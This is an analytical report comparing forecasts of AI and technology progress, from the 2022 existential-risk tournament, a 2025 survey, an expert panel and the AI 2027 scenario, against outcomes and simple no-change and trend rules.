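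The correction matters because, among hundreds of entries, some will do well by luck. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the price. If none of them had any real edge, around two would still look significantly better than the price by chance. Two did, the superforecaster median and a system from the company Cassi AI.

On the 57 resolved market questions, the superforecaster median had a Brier score of 0.083 and the price had 0.100, a skill score of 17%. The difference was −0.0173 (95% interval −0.0354 to −0.0016, uncorrected p = 0.017). Dominus argues that the other 526 tests are irrelevant to this result because it tests one hypothesis fixed in advance. On this view, the search did not pick out the superforecasters, because others had already named them, in particular *Not So Fast*, a July 2026 defence of superforecasters by Good Judgment, which sells their forecasts.

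The argument is sound for the superforecasters because they have been ForecastBench's human standard since 2024, so anyone studying the price would have tested them whatever their score. It is weaker for Cassi, whose result Dominus also interprets without correction, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi's system for ranking above the superforecasters on market questions.

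The evidence is thin even for the superforecasters, because all 57 questions come from a single round in July 2024 and the interval only just excludes zero. If the bootstrap interval is too narrow here, as bootstrap intervals were in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a corrected one could include zero.

The analysis also shows how much the date of a price affects the comparison. Its main test uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price the forecasters saw. On the 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Ten days of news therefore improved the score by 0.0076, nearly half of the superforecasters' lead. Some of the 442 losing entries may have done no worse than the older price. In a separate count of 273 leaderboard entries, without significance tests, 239 scored no better than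 the newer price but only 204 scored no better than the older one. The mismatch makes the test stricter for the superforecasters, if it affects them at all, since they had nine days to work on their answers and could look up newer prices.

The added-information test supports the same conclusion. Vaticinus Research ran it in log-odds on 23 superforecasters who had each answered at least 20 market questions. Their forecasts had a weight of 0.62 (p = 0.005), while the weight on the price was indistinguishable from zero. Across 25 rounds, AI models' forecasts added almost nothing to the price. In its preprint, Vaticinus Research cautions against using these weights to rank individual forecasters. Rankings of the AI entries by weight, estimated separately on random halves of the questions, had a correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

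The weight of 0.62 doesn't independently confirm Dominus's result, because it comes from the same round and nearly the same questions. Part of the superforecasters' gain could also come from correcting known biases in market prices, such as the tendency to overprice long shots, which a slightly better mechanical rule could also correct. Vaticinus Research tried to separate this effect from private knowledge, but one round had too few questions.

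## The 2022 forecasting tournament against two simple algorithms

No-change and trend rules need only past data, so they can serve as null models where no market price exists. Both were compared with human forecasters from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together superforecasters and experts in subjects relevant to humanity's survival. They estimated the chance of catastrophe from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, answered dozens of shorter-range questions, and then tried to persuade one another. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, but few people changed their minds.

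Williams, writing with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The experts who finished were probably an unusual group. Commenters on the announcement point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also quote the original report's finding that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members expect AI to become powerful soon. If the AI experts leaned towards fast progress, recruitment could be part of the reason.

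### How the people and the rules scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. These 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them that September and reported the gaps between groups in standard deviations. On a bell curve, a person one standard deviation above the median does better than about 84% of the others.

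Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. The institute calls this "overall performance parity" in its abstract, but the claim rests on the lack of a statistically significant difference, which is weaker evidence of parity than an equivalence test could provide.

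Both groups did far better than the public. The comparison sample, college graduates mostly from Britain and the United States, answered some of the same questions in a survey and scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Some of that gap may come from a difference in effort, since one tournament participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics.

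Individual participants did not beat either simple algorithm. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. The institute found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that they beat the trend algorithm.

Part of the no-change algorithm's success comes from rare events that did not happen, on which a person can at best tie it. Suppose 20 unrelated disasters each have a true probability of 2%. A forecaster who correctly says 2% every time will lose to the algorithm if none of them happens, which has a 67% chance. The margin is only 0.0004 on the Brier score, but it may be sizable in standard deviations if most people's scores on such questions are bunched close to zero.

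That explanation doesn't apply to AI. Benchmark records kept rising, so the no-change algorithm's forecasts for them must have been far too low, and it must have made up for this on other questions. The trend algorithm might have done well on AI, but the institute's summary of the results gives no score for either algorithm, overall or on the AI questions alone. It also doesn't specify how many years of data the trend algorithm used or how it handled a benchmark score near 100%.

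### The four AI outcomes

The experts and superforecasters performed equally well overall, but not on AI. The institute lists the probabilities that each group gave to the results AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal performance by July 2025. The benchmarks were MATH (problems from high-school mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

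| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' odds ÷ superforecasters' odds | Superforecasters with odds × 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.7 | 26% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.3 | 21% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 3.1 | 46% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 4.0 | 7% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 3.4 | 25% |

The last two columns are calculated from the institute's figures, taking each probability as the chance of a result at least as good as the real one. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the superforecasters' 9.3% on MATH is equivalent to odds of 0.093/0.907, or 0.103. Multiplying by 3.4 gives odds of 0.349, which is a probability of 26%.

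The experts' odds were between 2.7 and 4.3 times the superforecasters' on every question. Multiplying the superforecasters' odds by a single number therefore gives almost exactly the experts' average and comes within five percentage points of each of their four forecasts. Someone who knew nothing about AI beyond the superforecasters' numbers could have matched the experts this closely by leaning towards faster progress by the same factor each time.

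A moderately bullish person could have leaned by a factor of 3.4 without any special knowledge. If the superforecasters' uncertainty about a benchmark score followed a bell curve, shifting the curve up until its old 75th percentile became the new median would have had about the same effect, with an average of 25%. The superforecasters themselves thought there was a one-in-four chance of a score at or above that old 75th percentile, so the adjustment is well within the range they considered plausible.

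The factor of 3.4 comes from the experts' forecasts, so it measures how far they leaned and would not be a fair entry in the contest. But the argument also holds with a cruder factor, since doubling the superforecasters' odds would have raised their average to 17% and closed half the gap with the experts.

A rule that made a larger adjustment would have done better than the experts. The threshold in each of these questions is the actual outcome, so a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities should average about 50% over many questions. The experts averaged half that. Applying the factor of 3.4 twice would have brought the superforecasters' average to 49%. If the four outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated group would have an average as low as the experts' about 4% of the time, and one as low as the superforecasters' about 0.1% of the time. But better language models helped with all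 four, so the outcomes were not independent, and averages this low are more likely than those percentages.

The four questions can't show whether the experts knew which parts of AI would move fastest. Both groups found the QuALITY result least surprising and the Olympiad result most surprising, and they differed only in how they ordered MATH and MMLU. Progress on all four was faster than both groups expected. Testing whether the experts could tell faster areas from slower ones would require some AI questions where progress was slower than expected, to see whether the experts had been less confident about those.

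### Where expecting faster progress hurt

Climate technology did disappoint, and there the experts were further off.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

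On hydrogen, the experts were off by $4.00 and the superforecasters by $3.00. On carbon capture, they were off by 0.59 million and 0.31 million tonnes, respectively. Both groups expected far too much in each case, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters.

The experts forecast faster technological change than the superforecasters did on all six outcomes. This helped them on the four where change was fast and hurt them on the two where it was slow. A general tendency to expect fast progress would produce this pattern. If the experts' lead on AI had come from a better sense of how quickly technologies develop, we might expect them to have done at least as well as the superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture.

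Still, the evidence is weak because the six outcomes come from only two fields, and the questions within a field share causes. If each field's experts were equally likely to lean faster or slower than the superforecasters, the two fields would lean in the same direction half the time by chance.

The experts in the two fields were also different people, so the published averages don't show that any individual was bullish on both AI and hydrogen. The AI experts may have understood language models well while the climate experts misjudged their own field. Or specialists may tend to expect a lot from whatever technology they work on, which would be a narrower disposition than expecting fast progress in general.

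Superforecasters answered both sets of questions, and they predicted progress that was too slow in AI and too fast in climate technology. Shifting all their forecasts in the same direction would not have corrected both errors. Knowing that AI would exceed expectations while hydrogen lagged would have helped, but neither group's forecasts reflect that knowledge.

### Other traces of the experts' lean

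Participants also forecast some of the inputs to AI progress. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' median forecast for spending on the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. For yearly progress in algorithms, the superforecasters' range was 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the experts' was 0.15 to 0.23. For yearly growth in spending, the superforecasters' range was 6.4% to 11%, and the experts' was 5.7% to 19.5%. Although the experts' range was mostly higher, both were well below Epoch AI's default assumption of 34% to 91.4%.

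A commenter on *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya and Piper, 2023) reports from the tournament's results that the experts started with much higher forecasts of training costs and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. The commenter thought the experts' forecasts were too low even before they lowered them. Debate with the more cautious superforecasters could therefore have hidden some of the difference in disposition between the two groups, and some of the experts' knowledge.

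Worry about AI doesn't seem to explain the lean by itself. The original report, as quoted by a commenter on the tournament's announcement, found that the forecasters most and least concerned about AI risk agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. The institute later found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100. If bullish participants also gave higher risk estimates, their better accuracy on AI and worse accuracy on climate technology could have cancelled out. But the correlation would also be near zero if outlook and accuracy were unrelated.

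Experts haven't always expected faster progress than superforecasters. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU from professional forecasters. Ajeya and Piper recount that he found their forecasts for MATH surprisingly high, even though he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. The forecasters expected a record of 52% by 2025, and he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. AI systems reached 50% in 2022. So at least one AI researcher would have been less accurate than superforecasters on this question because he was too cautious, whereas experts did better in the tournament a year later because they were less cautious.

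An older survey shows that shifting every forecast in the same direction can fail within AI too. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. Progress turned out slower than they expected in games and robotics, but faster in language and programming. Moving all their dates earlier would have improved the language forecasts and worsened the robotics ones. The tournament's named AI outcomes all involve language or mathematics, where predicting faster progress was most likely to improve accuracy. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds the same order in later AI forecasts, with experts underestimating progress and superforecasters underestimating it more.

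More questions resolve in 2030 and could make the comparison more informative, because they cover both AI and climate technology. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%, though only five domain experts answered.

### The MATH trend in June 2022

The trend algorithm has no published scores on AI, so the best substitute is to rebuild a trend forecast from the records available at the time. MATH shows how fragile such a forecast can be. When the benchmark came out in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems. Published results had not improved by 28 June 2022, although Ajeya and Piper note that there was reportedly an unpublished score of about 20%. On 29 June, a paper introduced Google's Minerva language model, which solved 50%.

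The table continues the trend from January 2021, counting the time to late June 2022 as a year and a half. The date of the unpublished score is uncertain, and the middle row assumes it is June 2022.

| Latest score the rule knows | Straight line, June 2023 | S-curve, June 2023 | Straight line, June 2024 | S-curve, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (published, 28 June) | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 20% (unpublished) | 29% | 36% | 37% | 55% |
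| 50% (Minerva, 29 June) | 79% | 85% | 100% (capped) | 97% |

In the last row, the S-curve rises from log-odds of −2.59 to 0 in a year and a half, or by 1.72 a year. Two more years at that rate bring it to 3.45, or a score of 97%. With an information date one day earlier, the rule has no upward trend to continue, so it forecasts no change from 7%, and the two algorithms in the tournament would have given the same answer.

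The record in June 2023 was 69.6%, so the rule without Minerva was 63 points too low, and the rule with it was 9 or 15 points too high, depending on the curve. The rule with Minerva was too high because it extrapolated a jump after a long flat stretch as if it were a yearly pace. Using only the last 12 months of data would have increased the error, because both curves would have forecast 93% for June 2023. A no-change rule that included Minerva would have forecast 50%, about 20 points too low.

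A single jump also gives little basis for setting the margin of error. The random-walk formula requires an estimate of the yearly shocks, and MATH had provided only one change from which to estimate both the pace and the shocks. Anyone building the baseline in July 2022 would have had to take the size of the shocks from other benchmarks, and that further choice could change the rule's score.

For 2024, the experts' median forecast was 80%, and they gave a 5% chance to a score above 95%. They gave the actual outcome a 21.4% chance, so the actual score must lie between 80% and 95%. Their median was therefore too low and the S-curve's forecast of 97% was too high, and it is quite possible that the two missed by similar amounts.

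Minerva also complicates the comparison between the groups. Participants submitted their first forecasts around July and their final ones around October. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only about a 5% chance that the 2024 record would be above 55%, so many of them had apparently not taken the new result into account. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher. They may have better understood where the field was going, or they may just have heard about the paper, which came out as the first forecasts were due. Knowing about the paper would have given them relevant information, but a trend rule using data up to the same date would also include its result.

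### A steadier benchmark

The trend rule has a better chance on MMLU because there is a substantial gain to extend, even without a last-minute jump. The best score rose from 44% when the benchmark came out in September 2020 to 68% in June 2022. An S-curve with a floor of 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options, and a ceiling of 100% forecasts 81% for June 2023 and 90% for June 2024. A straight line forecasts 82% and 95%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% before June 2023, so both forecasts for that date were about five points too low.

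Forecasters had done worse on the same benchmark, MMLU, a year earlier. In 2021, Steinhardt's forecasters expected a score of 57% by June 2022 and thought the actual score of 68% very unlikely. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 7.2% probability to the 2024 outcome, a score at least as high as GPT-4's 86.4%, and the experts gave it 25%. A trend rule centred on 90% would very probably have given it a higher probability than either group did. It would probably have beaten the experts by more than the experts beat the superforecasters.

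Comparing forecasters with a simple rule is harder on the Olympiad question. A no-change rule would have received the worst possible score. A trend rule needs earlier scores to extend, and in 2022 AI systems had no series of Olympiad results. Someone building the rule could have used MATH scores instead, but would then have had to decide which MATH score corresponds to a gold medal, and that takes case-by-case judgment.

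## Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026 against trend rules

Anyone who wants a trend forecast for the AI questions in the 2022 tournament has to rebuild it from old records. For 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published extrapolations for three benchmarks in February of that year, within weeks of a survey in which 421 people forecast the same benchmarks and several other measures of AI progress.

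AI Digest, a website about trends in AI, ran the survey and recruited people mainly through its newsletter and X posts. Epoch AI, which analysed the answers, reports that 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch thinks the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else.

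The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025. OpenAI announced scores for its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open, and the figures in brackets include them. The last column, calculated here, divides the actual change by the forecast change, using the first starting value in each row. A figure above 1 means the measure rose more than forecast.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual ÷ forecast change |
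|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

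The FrontierMath forecast nearly matched the outcome because it combined two sets of answers that were wrong in opposite directions. The median before o3 was around 30% below the outcome, and the median after it was around 10% too high. OpenAI measured the starting score of 24%, while Epoch measured the final score, and Epoch's best result for o3 was 18.7%. The OSWorld result is hard to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the first and last scores come from partly different tests.

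### People against the published trend

Three of the benchmarks have a trend forecast for January 2026. The errors below were calculated for this report as the forecast minus the outcome. They are in percentage points for the first two rows. The no-change rule uses the starting value before o3.

| Benchmark | People | Error | Trend rule | Error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | +7.1 | 87% | +6.1 | −25.9 |
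| Cybench | 62% | −20 | 66% | −16 | −47 |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | −0.03 | 0.73 | −0.40 | −0.53 |

The trend forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are the high-elicitation versions, based on the best public results. On both benchmarks, the trend rule was slightly closer to the actual scores than the people were. Pimpale and colleagues also give the SWE-bench forecast as 85% in one place, which would reduce the trend rule's error to 4.1 points. Two benchmarks are far too few to establish that the rule was better, but these results don't suggest that 421 people with a strong interest in AI improved on it.

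The respondents also had an advantage over the trend rule, because many of them knew that o3 had already scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The rule could not use that score because it needs a model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, and o3 did not come out until April 2025. A no-change rule starting from o3's score would have been 9.2 points too low, not much worse than the respondents, who were 7.1 points too high.

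Some of the written explanations show how people made less accurate forecasts than the trend rule. On Cybench, Epoch found that some respondents ignored the past trend and reasoned that the benchmark was hard. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because these would invite scrutiny. Both arguments implied a slower rise in the published record, which went from 35% to 82%. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that programming suited reasoning models and that companies were working hard to raise the score. Epoch considers those arguments broadly right, but they did not lead to a more accurate forecast than a fitted curve, and Epoch is puzzled that the record stopped at 81%.

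On RE-Bench, the people's median forecast was very close to the outcome and beat the trend rule, but the comparison is unfair to the rule. The question was about the best score anyone would report. Pimpale and colleagues made no high-elicitation forecast because they had only METR's results, and METR had not tried hard to get the best out of each model. The outcome is also uncertain, because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Some individuals, however, forecast scores above 1.82, which Epoch estimates is the highest score possible. The trend rule could not have done so, because its curve levels off at 1.67.

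Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the outcome (calculated here from Epoch's figures), almost exactly the intended share. Coverage ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. For revenue, it was only 58%.

### Errors in both directions

The figures in the last column of the first table range from 0.1 to 2.3, so no single adjustment would have corrected all the forecasts. Doubling every forecast change would have nearly corrected the revenue forecast, but it would have put the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified at 121% and public concern at 3.6%.

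A lean doesn't help much even on the benchmarks alone. The five benchmark figures average about 1.2, so with hindsight a builder might have increased every forecast gain by a fifth. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, this would have left the average error at about 10 points, or reduced it to about 8 points if the builder had started from the scores that include o3. The increase improves the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsens those for SWE-bench Verified.

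Respondents underestimated revenue the most. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch puts the true figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, but even tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, more than a third below the outcome of $30.4 billion. A trend rule would also have given too low a figure, because growth sped up to about 4.8 times in a year.

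On public concern, the simplest rule did best: a no-change forecast of 0.45% would have missed by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the respondents missed by almost 1.4. Epoch compares this to economists' frequent complaint that technologists tend to overrate the importance of their own technology. The respondents expected the public to notice AI much sooner than it did. This is also a bias, but an always-fast rule for benchmarks wouldn't capture it.

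The outcomes of the survey's yes-or-no questions favoured forecasts of fast progress more clearly. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in each of four areas. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings and dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework. The three medians have an average Brier score of 0.26 (calculated here), slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. An always-fast rule that gave each rise an 80% chance would have scored 0.04. But three questions with the same answer can't show whether anyone could tell a likely rise from an unlikely one, and OpenAI decides its own ratings.

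Epoch also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group tended to give more aggressive benchmark forecasts, but its mean score on the five benchmarks was slightly lower, at −0.014 against +0.059 for the second group (higher is better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2). The difference was not significant (p = 0.39). The 95% interval for the second group's lead, calculated here from that p-value, is roughly −0.09 to +0.24, which is narrow compared with the spread between individuals.

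Being bullish therefore helped little or not at all on these five questions, mainly because the median forecast was already close to the outcome on two of them and too high on a third. The interval reflects only the variation between people, who all forecast the same five benchmarks over the same year. If all five had beaten expectations, the bullish group would probably have done better.

### The expert panel and the benchmarks of 2026

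The outcomes were much more one-sided for the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records the panel's first FrontierMath forecasts, made in the summer of 2025, when participants saw a best score of 19%, dated 16 April. The institute asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in late 2025 and about METR's 80% time horizon in spring 2026. This horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, and it is shorter than the more often quoted 50% horizon.

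| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Value reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | well below 23% | well below 23% | 33% or more around the end of 2025 |
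| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

The "well below 23%" entries come from Todd, who forecast 23% and found that this was well above average in all three groups. The FrontierMath figure for September 2026 also comes from him.

That figure is surprising even given the experts' stated uncertainty. The median expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2030 was 93%, so the typical expert gave AI systems only a one-in-four chance of exceeding that level by then. AI systems passed it more than four years before that date.

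The table shows how two trend rules, calculated for this report, would have done on FrontierMath. The best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. One rule continues that rise from April 2025 as a straight line, and the other as an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. The human forecasters' figures for September 2026 are interpolated between their forecasts for the end of 2025 and the end of 2027.

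| Date | Public | Experts | Straight line | S-curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 27% | 31% | 34% | 77% | 40.7% |
| September 2026 | 31% | 40% | 50% | 98% | 94% |

The straight line was much more accurate than the S-curve for the end of 2025, but much less accurate nine months later. Someone choosing between them in January 2026 would have had good reason to drop the S-curve, just before its forecast proved nearly correct. Both rules are based on a single rise over ten months, so neither deserves much confidence.

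Still, even the straight line was closer than the experts on both dates, and the experts were closer than the public. The experts forecast 78% of the straight line's gain by the end of 2025 and 62% by the end of 2027. In effect, they forecast like a trend rule with a lean towards slow progress. Forecasters who gave lower numbers often argued that the fastest progress was over and the flat part of the S-curve was near. An S-curve is steepest at about half its ceiling, so at a score of 19% this argument would make sense only if the ceiling were below about 40%.

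Todd traces his own errors to similar choices. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. He also judged gains in percentage points at first, although log-odds would have worked better. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, which brought his method closer to a well-built trend rule, and he reports that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

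The programming benchmark provides less data for a trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, and Todd gives a figure of 53% by the end of that year. These percentages are less precise than they sound. A commenter on the institute's post points out that the benchmark had only 15 problems, and that each of the top four models before GPT-5.2 had solved just one. The experts' forecast for 2026 therefore amounted to about one more problem, and GPT-5.2 solved four more. Together, the four earlier models had solved three different problems, so the commenter thinks the jump from one to five exaggerates the underlying progress.

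### Two doubling times

METR's time horizon allows a cleaner comparison, because it has a well-known trend with two candidate doubling times, the older one of seven months and the faster one of four. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The rule below starts from that value and that date, and it assumes that the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon. From there to the end of the year is about 8.4 months, so the seven-month version gives

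1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

The table also shows the doubling time that each forecast implies. All the doubling times for people's forecasts, and both of the trend rule's forecasts, were calculated for this report.

| Entrant | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
| Rule, older trend | 3.4 hours | 7 months |
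| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| Todd | 6 hours | 4.2 months |
| Rule, faster trend | 6.4 hours | 4 months |

The forecasts of experts and superforecasters almost match the older trend. The public forecast slightly slower progress, and none of the three groups' forecasts resembles the faster trend. Todd's forecast does, and in October 2026 he considered it on track. Anyone who knew only the last record and a doubling time that METR had published a year earlier could have matched the median expert on this question. This doesn't show that the experts used the rule, since they could have reached the same median in other ways.

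Their longer forecasts suggest that many of them expected the trend to slow down. For an 80% horizon of eight hours, the older, slower doubling time gives September 2027 and the faster one gives February 2027. The superforecasters' date was 2028, the experts' was 2030, and the public's median was 2037, all later than either doubling time gives.

The comparison depends heavily on the information date. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. A rule starting from that result gives 6.7 hours at the older doubling time and 11.9 at the faster one. Moving the information date 18 days later nearly doubles both forecasts. Anyone who compared the panel with a rule fitted in mid-May would wrongly conclude that the experts' forecasts were far below the older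 trend.

### When the most bullish group wins by default

On FrontierMath, the outcome was above everyone's forecast, so the higher a forecast was, the more accurate it was. The experts scored better than the public and may have known more about mathematics and AI, but their score can't confirm that. The white paper finds that experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions, so a year of fast progress would have favoured them in any case.

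People who had forecast other subjects more accurately did not consistently expect faster or slower AI progress. The white paper compares the AI forecasts of some members of the public with their accuracy scores from earlier studies. Those with lower scores tended to expect faster progress on drug discovery, driverless taxis and the Millennium Prize Problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics), while those with higher scores tended to expect faster progress on investment in AI and the use of AI companions. All the correlations were weak, between −0.2 and 0.27.

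OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, a result that favoured forecasters who expected fast progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054. The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, although he was more bullish than most on the benchmarks. No trend rule was available for comparison, because no AI system had solved such a problem before and partial progress on one has no natural score.

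Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd reports that it has had none. An always-fast rule applied to the whole economy as well as AI benchmarks would have done worse than those forecasters on these questions.

### AI 2027 as an always-fast rule with a discount

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. Its many dated figures let readers treat it as a bullish forecast and estimate how much to slow it down. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, did this in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They gave each figure a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

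In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75% after more data came in. An event that the scenario places 20 months after publication would take 31 months at 65% of the scenario's pace and 27 months at 75%.

The individual measures differ widely, as these examples from Lifland and Kokotajlo and from Todd show.

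| Measure | AI 2027 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

SWE-bench Verified scores started at 72%, so they rose by only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, so discounting the scenario's pace makes the revenue forecast worse. At 75% of that pace, September 2026 corresponds to about late April 2026 in the scenario. If the scenario's revenue grows steadily between the two dates in the table, the discounted forecast is about $25 billion (calculated here), further below the actual $65 billion than the original forecast was.

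METR's time horizon shows that the choice of comparison can matter as much as the data. The 80% horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. The averaging method also affects the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% when they first averaged within categories of prediction. Averaging the predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower figures, but someone who disagrees about which predictions duplicate one another could reasonably prefer the higher ones.

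*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later assessment by the scenario's team, puts progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. It dropped some predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. One of these was the SWE-bench forecast, which actual results fell short of, so part of the apparent rise since February may come from the change of measures. The scenario's biggest miss was its forecast of public attention to AI, and the survey's respondents had made the same mistake.

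People outside the team have reached other figures. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged in autumn 2025 that progress was about one month behind the scenario. A commenter pointed out that the scenario was only about four months old at the date in question, so a one-month delay means progress was 20% to 25% slower than in the scenario.

Events were likely to run somewhat behind the scenario even if its authors' beliefs were sound. They wrote it around the course of events they thought most likely, which Todd notes was earlier than their median. Lifland, for example, had a median of 2030 for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers, but the scenario places it in 2027. A discount on the scenario therefore partly reflects the gap between a most likely date and a median date, as well as any error about the speed of AI.

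### Company leaders and the six-month claim

Todd's October 2026 comparison extends the idea to the heads of AI companies. The other groups had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, and company leaders were mostly the only ones who had been too optimistic, though only slightly. It would have worked well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

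One well-known prediction shows why the leaders' forecasts should be discounted. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such forecasts with discussion, includes the judgment that he was probably wrong, though the true share may have been quite high. The prediction is hard to score partly because nobody had agreed on whose code to count.

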